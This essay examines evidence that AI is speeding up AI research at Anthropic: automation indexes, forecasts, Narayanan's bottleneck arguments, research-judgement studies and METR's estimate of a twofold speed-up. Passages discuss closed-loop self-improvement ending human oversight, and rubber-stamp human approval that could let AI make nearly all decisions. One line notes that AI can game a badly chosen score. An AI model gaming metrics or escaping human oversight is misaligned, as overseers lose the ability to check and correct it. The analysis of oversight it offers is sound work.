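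Choosing goals is an obvious candidate for the last 20%, since Anthropic saw a large gap there between Claude and people. Deciding how to measure success is a related task. Cindy Wu, responding on X to an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argued that somebody has to define a score before it can be improved. AI can raise a badly chosen score without doing what people wanted. In her view, turning vague ideas into goals that AI can't game is most of the work of building general AI.

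In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that AI research already has good measures of general progress. One is a model's loss on text held back from its training. His other suggestions include how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that methods developed for one narrow measure often work elsewhere. For instance, researchers built the Transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images.

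Wu also objected that progress depends on new data and training environments, which somebody has to create. Patel answered with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers do without expertise in any other field.

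Patel's answer is stronger for pretraining than for research as a whole. A lab can easily check whether a new data filter lowers the loss, so Claude could plausibly lead that work soon. It is much harder to check whether a project is worth six months of a team's time, or whether a model with better scores is also safe to release. If tasks like these make up a small part of Anthropic's list, the index could pass 90% on schedule and still leave out the decisions that matter most.

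Even 100% at AL4 would fall short of RSI, because people would still set the goals, monitor Claude and approve its results. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that even AL5 would mean an AI building its own successor, because AL5 seems to describe autonomy within a task, and people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise.

### Speed-ups and slowdowns

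Lifland and colleagues note that their extrapolation leaves out any speed-up from automation, which would make the date earlier. In the straight-line example, the share takes 17.8 months to rise the remaining 74 points at the pace seen between February and August, and reaches 100% in February 2028. If it rose 1.5 times as fast on average, it would take 11.9 months and reach 100% in August 2027.

The data already include some of that effect, because Claude was helping with the research while the index rose. A forecaster who adds a speed-up should therefore count only the help beyond what Claude gave in those six months.

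A deliberate slowdown could also delay the date. It could hold the index down even if Claude's abilities kept improving, and an extrapolation from 2026 would then be too high. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown in their overall forecast. They also wrote that they had published quickly because the topic was urgent and that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

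Mowshowitz was less confident than the AI Futures Project that SAR would arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the probability below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming no effort to slow down. He was responding to the group's whole update, but one of his reasons applies directly to the automation curve. He wrote that observations of the past are noisy and that, in an exponential process, "small changes in how fast things accelerate can become dramatic differences" in when things happen.

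### A nine-month forecast from inside Anthropic

Some people at Anthropic may have much more direct evidence than the index. In a podcast episode released on 15 October, Patel said that an unnamed contact at the company had given him a nine-month horizon for AI to beat human researchers at AI research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026), the contact referred to internal information but gave no details of the model, the tests or any other evidence. Patel did not define "beating".

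Nine months from the episode's release is mid-July 2027, a few months before the date the AI Futures Project derived from the automation levels. The contact was predicting SAR if "beating" meant that a lab would choose AI researchers over the best people working without AI. The claim would be much weaker if it meant that AI would do better on well-specified experiments, since Anthropic said in June that Claude could already match or beat skilled people at carrying those out.

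The index can't test the forecast under either meaning. As EconoTimes points out, it tracks how people and Claude divide the work and how people supervise it, not whether Claude is the better researcher. A company might let Claude lead a task that the best human would do better, because Claude is cheap and good enough, or keep a person in charge of a task that Claude does better, because mistakes would be serious. The contact could therefore be right with the index at 60%, or wrong with it at 95%. A fairer test would give Claude and strong researchers the same open-ended problem and the same computing budget, then compare what they discover.

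An insider's forecast deserves some weight, because Anthropic's staff use models before the public does and see results that the company does not release. But this one is anonymous and second-hand, so outsiders cannot tell whether the contact was describing a formal internal forecast or a personal hunch, or whether colleagues agreed.

Patel's own forecast allows more time than the contact's. In late November he wrote that he expected superintelligence by 2030, calling this "a wild claim" and saying that current AI was worse than people at almost everything. He expects AI to become unusually good at AI research first, because so much of that research has measurable results. He thinks such systems could then make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. "By 2030" includes the contact's dates of 2027 and 2028, but Patel's forecast would also hold if AI took two years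 longer than the contact expected to beat human researchers.

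## Arvind Narayanan's case that delegated tasks do not mean faster progress

Extending Anthropic's curve may show when Claude will lead most of the company's research, but not whether the research will then go faster. In September, Arvind Narayanan responded to the chart in a note on his Substack, aisnakeoil. He welcomed Anthropic's openness but objected to speculation about superintelligence and an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-sustaining rise in AI capability). He did not think the chart implied that either was close.

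Narayanan sums up his case by listing, in order, six things he says are not equivalent: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He does not define the terms, but the rest of his note suggests what would have to be true for each to lead to the next.

| Link | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Task delegation to task automation | AI finishes the tasks it receives without people directing or checking the work |
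| Task automation to process automation | The tasks add up to the whole research process, or AI also does the work that connects them |
| Process automation to faster progress | The extra output is useful, and nothing else holds progress back |
| Faster progress to RSI | AI can keep the improvement going without people, with each generation building the next |
| RSI to intelligence explosion | Each generation adds enough to the next that progress keeps accelerating, despite limits outside the lab |

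Anthropic's 26% measures task delegation, because at AL4 a person still makes the request and approves the result. Automating the task, which is AL5, would remove both steps, and Anthropic found no work at that level.

### Software engineering as a precedent

Narayanan expects the AL4 share to approach 100% without a sudden change in the pace of research, because he thinks something similar has already happened in software. A year before he wrote, many people hoped or feared that software output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. They expected companies to build their own tools and drop their vendors, and engineers to become obsolete. By his account, AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need engineers. They ship software moderately faster, but he says it is unclear whether users are better off, and companies are still learning about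 the problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. He concedes that AI research may not follow the same pattern.

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explain the result by comparing software work to a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, execute the plan, and deliver something they can vouch for. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer but barely touched the other two, which require a deep understanding of the code and the business. They cite research in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time. Under Amdahl's law, instant and perfect coding by AI would let a developer at the bottom of that range do 1.1 times as much work, and one at the top 2.6 times as much. They also doubt that better AI will reduce the work of deciding what to build, because once every company can delegate a decision to AI, it no longer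 gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions.

The best support for this comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for managing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, produced about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. Their commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, the packaged versions meant for users.

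Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to people's work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. Elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means that extra code is worth little without extra review. For illustration, give code (C) and human review (R) equal weight and set both to 1 at the start. The standard formula for a stage's output is then:

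output = (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

The gains shrank again once the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

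This evidence fits Narayanan's account, but he and Kapoor had already cited it when they proposed the sandwich, so it is not an independent test of their idea. The evidence also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, including the code an AI lab writes for its own research.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied internal work at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review. By April 2026 AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and the monthly number per active developer had risen 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3.

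He and his colleagues can't credit AI with all of that increase. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to the developer's own use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and AI may or may not have caused it. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The proportion of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, though the number of reverts per developer did.

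A doubling is more than the "moderate" increase that Narayanan describes. But Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests rose even more, to about 2.5 times what they would otherwise have been, while releases rose to only 1.3 times. The study by He and colleagues did not measure the value of the added code, so the gain at their company could have shrunk in the same way.

The findings on code review fit Narayanan's argument less well. The load on each human reviewer doubled, and the company responded by relying on automated review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. So people were a bottleneck, but the company partly avoided it by having them check less. The stable revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it would not reveal slower damage to the codebase.

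The precedent also applies only partly to AI research. Software needs users, and people want only so many new apps. An AI lab uses its own research, so a training method that halves the compute for a given result is useful as soon as it works. We can therefore infer little about a lab from the weak demand in the app marketplaces. Deciding what to try and checking the results are more likely to slow a lab down, as they do a software company.

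Even with these bottlenecks, the gain in research could be substantial. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before. All his economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The models assume that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, but Anthropic's warning about its eightfold figure gives reason to doubt that. Kwa is a researcher at METR but was giving his personal opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

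### The work between tasks

Narayanan expects a human bottleneck to remain even if the AL5 share reaches 100%, because he reads AL5 as autonomy only on individual tasks. He argues that people can delegate to AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but will keep the essential work of connecting the tasks. For example, a researcher might notice an odd number in one experiment, connect it with a failure on another project, and abandon the week's plan, none of which would have been part of the week's assigned tasks.

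This prediction is hard to test, because whatever people still do can count as work between tasks. The amount of that work matters more for the pace of progress than whether any exists. If it takes up 20% of researchers' time today, automating everything else could make them at most five times as productive, whereas at 2% the limit is fifty times. Narayanan's note includes no estimate of this share, so an engineer could accept his description of the work and still expect a very large speed-up.

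### Tests of research judgement

AI might also learn to do the work between tasks, much of which is judging which ideas to pursue and when to drop them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading AI conference.

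The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. They also proposed ideas similar to the authors' first approaches, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of a certain kind could work, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

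The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The group also acknowledged that it was known for its views on RSI and had recruited some collaborators who did not share them.

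Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reached a much more favourable result on a narrower kind of judgement. They wrote eight AI research problems, covering work such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The coding agent was the same in every run, so coding skill did not affect the comparison between models. Every attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one high-end graphics processor.

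Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline, so models were compared with the best of a few experts rather than the best of all 24. The score was the computing time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert's best result took the full 40 hours and a model matched it after 20, the model scored 2.

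Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true advantage could be slight or more than fourfold. It refused one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone barely changed the result.

Since December 2025 the leading models have become quicker at reaching a good answer, with their efficiency on this measure doubling about every three months. The quality of their best answers, compared with the experts', has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

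TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, and its problems come with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. In the runs they read, models were worse than experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

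None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the successful ones combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so beating them on these problems did not require invention, and the finding is weak evidence that AI lacks creativity.

Both studies tested Opus 4.8, which makes them easier to reconcile. It scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the experts, but failed badly at open-ended research. An AI can evidently be good at choosing the next experiment when it has a clear score to improve, but poor at deciding what would settle a vague question. How much this slows a lab depends on how much of its progress comes from each kind of work, which Kirgis and colleagues said they did not know. Opus 5.5 is much stronger than Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, so the failures from the summer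 may not describe newer models.

In his September note, Narayanan set aside his group's findings about AI's weaknesses because AI might soon overcome those weaknesses. He based his argument instead on obstacles that he thinks would remain even if AI had better judgement.

### More research without more progress

One of those obstacles is what he calls the "production-progress paradox". Individual scientists have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. People can count extra papers and experiments immediately but may need years to learn which ones mattered, so they pursue the wrong thing. Narayanan thinks AI makes this worse because researchers who use the same few models will have similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that turn to AI-led research.

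The paradox is probably less of a problem for AI than for most sciences, because a lab can train a model and soon find out whether it performs better. It is more serious for ideas that take years to show results. If a lab's agents all recombine known methods, as they mostly did on TasteVal, the lab's models could improve steadily while nobody looks for a successor to the Transformer.

METR later estimated, in Mowshowitz's summary, that by November Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. People at Anthropic were still directing or supervising the work in August. If the estimate is right, progress can speed up a great deal before a lab automates the whole research process, and delegating tasks to AI may have been enough to cause this speedup.

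Narayanan could reply that METR relied on an index of benchmark scores, which may rise faster than real progress. But the feedback loop requires only models that are better at AI research, and TasteVal is some evidence that they are. METR's finding does not establish that RSI will follow, because a lab can move twice as fast with people still in charge.

### Keeping the loop open

Narayanan also argues that RSI would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks are external. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the shadow evaluations in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives compute and data from real-world experiments as examples. It adds that some bottlenecks become visible only when they start to limit progress. For example, few people appreciated how much energy infrastructure AI would need before companies began spending hundreds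 of billions of dollars on data centres.

A calculation by Jaffe and Sherburn suggests that people's remaining role could matter a great deal. They put TasteVal's rate of improvement into an economic model of recursive self-improvement, assuming that the trend would continue and apply to frontier research. If AI directed every experiment and the lab spent nothing on human researchers, algorithmic progress would sustain itself under most of the model's plausible values for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the upper half of those values, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

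Narayanan considers the human bottleneck a good thing. He argues that people don't have to take part in every task, as long as they have enough points of contact with the process to oversee it and labs invest in human understanding and control of AI. Full RSI could end that oversight. He therefore thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, is a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds, superintelligence or levels of harm. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it can be done safely.

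This proposal makes the most sense if the human bottleneck is partly a choice. If research always needed people, no lab could fully automate it and a ban would be unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that the technical barriers may disappear, but write that society can still choose to keep people accountable.

A regulator would still have to decide how much human involvement keeps a loop open. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. If a rule required only human approval, an AI lab could comply by having people approve work this way while AI made nearly all the decisions.

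## METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing

Narayanan argues that AI can take over most of a lab's tasks without speeding up its progress. Anthropic's index can't settle that argument, but METR's estimate is directly relevant to it. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

METR based its estimate on published benchmark scores and on internal evidence that it could not publish. The published scores are quite good evidence that progress has sped up, but METR relied much more on its own judgement to estimate the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

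### What METR examined

METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the material also included employee surveys. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, adds measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

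Anthropic could still turn down individual requests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR therefore could not run its own tests on the models that turned out to matter most.

The benchmark calculation uses only scores and dates, not the R&D Automation Index. METR might have considered the index when it judged how much AI was contributing, since it looked at data on AI usage, but Bot Mutiny and Lorica don't mention it in their summaries of the evidence. Either way, METR did not get the doubling by converting the 26% into a speed.

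### Turning benchmark scores into a speed

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Both rely on item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and puts both on the same scale. In its standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

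expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the method estimates all these values together, it can rank two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link these to Epoch AI's public data, so an AECI score is not directly comparable with a public ECI score.

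The formula also shows why easy benchmarks stop being useful. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88%, and one at 170 scores 98%. The first ten points of capability add 38 percentage points to the score and the next ten add only 10, so a few mislabelled questions could noticeably change the estimate for the strongest model. METR warned that models were increasingly saturating Anthropic's benchmarks. The full title of its follow-up on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

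To detect a change of pace, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen breakpoint. The speed-up is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. If scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 30, the company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The choice of breakpoint can greatly change the result when few models come after it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Claude Mythos Preview, compares two of Anthropic's estimates from that spring. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, with the break at Opus 4.6. The second estimate almost entirely reflected the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which the post estimates from the graph at about 8 points in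 two months.

By the autumn, METR could include models from several more months. Its main analysis found that AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then.

### Why unreleased models change the picture

METR dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees. Launch dates are a worse guide to research speed because they also reflect decisions about safety testing and marketing. If a company starts holding each model back for four months instead of one, its launches will temporarily slow down even though its researchers are working as fast as before.

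The unreleased models also helped METR tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump, since the two look the same right after a big release. If Mythos was a one-off jump, later models should improve from a higher starting point at the old rate of about 15 points a year. If the pace changed, they should keep improving at almost 30 points a year. After six months, the two predictions differ by about 7 points. Mowshowitz thought the unreleased models ruled out a one-off jump. Anthropic had given an estimated speed-up of about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, and adding the latest of the unreleased models raised it to about 1.9.

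Both explanations could be partly right. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. The distinction matters more for forecasts than for describing the past year, because a jump counts towards the progress Anthropic has already made but won't recur every year. If this version is right, someone extending the trend should use the 1.63.

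The graph also has fewer independent data points than it appears to. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of one pretrained model. The two models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, each pair is evidence of only one underlying advance.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the most weight on the study's unreleased models, writing that the acceleration is visible only when they are included. That is slightly too strong, since Anthropic had estimated a slope 1.86 times as steep in the spring, but the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration convincing. Wildeford also pointed out that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users, so they can do far more even with the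 same model. An outsider who judges AI's usefulness for research by trying a public chatbot is therefore using an older model with far less compute.

### How uncertain is the doubling?

METR gave several figures, and they describe different kinds of uncertainty.

| Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 2 | The overall judgement of most of METR's team, using all the evidence |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not have surprised the team |
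| 1.9 | The main AECI analysis |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval for the main analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Results of the AECI analysis under other assumptions |
| 1.4 | The result when models from all developers are included |

Even the lower end of the confidence interval is a large acceleration. But as Brinsa points out, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for uncertainty about which models to include or how to build the scale.

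The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the scale matters. Item response theory requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and test results do little to settle which assumption is right. For example, three models finished a year apart might score 130, 145 and 174 under one assumption, so the yearly gain rises from 15 points to 29 and the pace of progress nearly doubles. Under another, they might score 130, 145 and 162, and progress speeds up by only 13%. The models rank in the same order under both assumptions, which differ in how much harder the hardest tasks are than the medium ones. Brinsa reports that, according to METR, most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out a small speed-up.

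However, all of these alternatives gave a figure above 1. Anyone who thinks Anthropic's progress did not accelerate at all has to argue that the scores themselves are misleading, for example because training has come to resemble the tests more closely.

The figure of 1.4 also raises the question of what to compare Anthropic with. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In the second case, the other developers' scores are a poor baseline, and 1.9 may be closer to the truth. METR also noted that the real acceleration could be lower because Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025.

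METR's overall judgement of "about twice" therefore relies on more than the AECI, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. It also applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable answer. An Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Readers could take this to mean that new models come out twice as often, or that they become useful in every kind of work twice as fast. METR did not measure either, and considered the link between its benchmarks and wider real-world ability uncertain.

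### What caused the acceleration

Anthropic's models could have improved faster because the company bought more chips, hired more people or got more help from AI. METR was confident only about compute. It had seen how much Anthropic used in each part of training, so it ruled out faster growth in training compute.

Compute was already growing during the earlier period, so it could explain an acceleration only if it had started growing much faster. Suppose, for illustration, that AECI points track effective compute, and that in the earlier period training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms tripled efficiency each year. Effective compute then grew 12-fold a year. Doubling that pace means two 12-fold increases in a year, or 144-fold. If algorithms were still improving threefold, training compute would have had to grow 48-fold in one year. Even progress at 1.3 times the earlier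 pace would have required about 8-fold growth in training compute. Evaluators with the company's compute records could hardly overlook such a jump, which probably explains why METR was so much firmer here than elsewhere.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that counting experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase in Anthropic's pace, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI contributes 0.8 of the additional 1.0, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace. The 80% is a share of the increase, not of the research AI does, so if the true pace were only 1.3 times the old one, AI would contribute only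 0.24.

According to the September index, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026. By then, the AECI slope in METR's analysis had been steeper for four months, so Claude's leading role can't explain the start of the acceleration. Other factors may have caused it, as METR thought, or AI may have helped while people still directed nearly all the work.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls in October, employees voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The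 figure is also an estimate of labour uplift, so it is compatible with the company as a whole moving only twice as fast.

None of this proves that AI was the main cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence that it was, and according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The 80% figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people who had seen much more than their readers.

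METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, which agrees with the absence of any AL5 work in Anthropic's index. However, researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that AI might soon be able to.

### The next year

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no strong diminishing returns, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind these findings.

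This finding is hard to evaluate without that analysis. For instance, a shortage of experiment compute might not show up until AI proposes many more experiments than a lab can run. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who studies how fast AI could improve itself, still thinks a compute bottleneck is plausible somewhat later (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). But the finding counts against the idea that Anthropic had already used up the benefits of AI assistance by October. METR's staff had asked about limits inside the company and did not identify one that looked likely to constrain progress soon.

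### What Anthropic redacted

METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, but it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

An outsider would most want to see these details. Estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, would show directly whether better methods explain the rise in scores, but they might also show a competitor which methods work. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, added that the details were commercially sensitive. According to Brinsa, McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions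 matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Mowshowitz read the report as implying that the benchmark argument was only the part METR could publish, and that the full case was stronger. He may be right, since most of the team settled on a doubling despite an analysis that allowed any factor from 1.1 to 2.9. But METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Another team with the same documents might have settled on 1.5 or 2.5.

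Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence matters. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That risk would encourage METR to be polite about Anthropic, but it is less obvious that it would bias the estimate in either direction.

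METR originally planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

### Anthropic's own threshold

A doubling matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to safety measures as its models improve, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, to meet the threshold Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

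In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put itself below this level. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe its pace had doubled.

According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just under the threshold of 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two", which is also accurate for 1.97 but doesn't show how close it is to the threshold.

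METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had been harsher about the February report, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

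In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the policy and thought the company had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

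Because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without agreeing that its research had already doubled in speed. That caution would be reasonable, because METR compared the past year with the average pace since March 2024, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic averaged 15 points a year in the earlier period but reached a sustained pace of 18 at its fastest, then 29 points a year is 1.9 times the average but 1.6 times the fastest pace. The condition about causes is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that AI be a plausible explanation, and METR thought AI was the main one.

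Nearly four months passed between 15 July and the amended filing. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in almost eight months. Brinsa considers this delay more important than the speed-up, because outside oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. As models improve faster, more progress goes undisclosed during a delay of the same length.

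### Who was surprised

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR said it would not be surprised by a speed-up as low as about 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it somewhat less likely that their expectations biased the estimate upwards. Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

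Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, because he had already made the large changes, and he was surprised that so many others were surprised. He pointed out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that people inside the labs had been warning for some time that progress was accelerating. He thought anyone who changed their mind a great deal in November was probably right to do so but had misjudged the earlier evidence.

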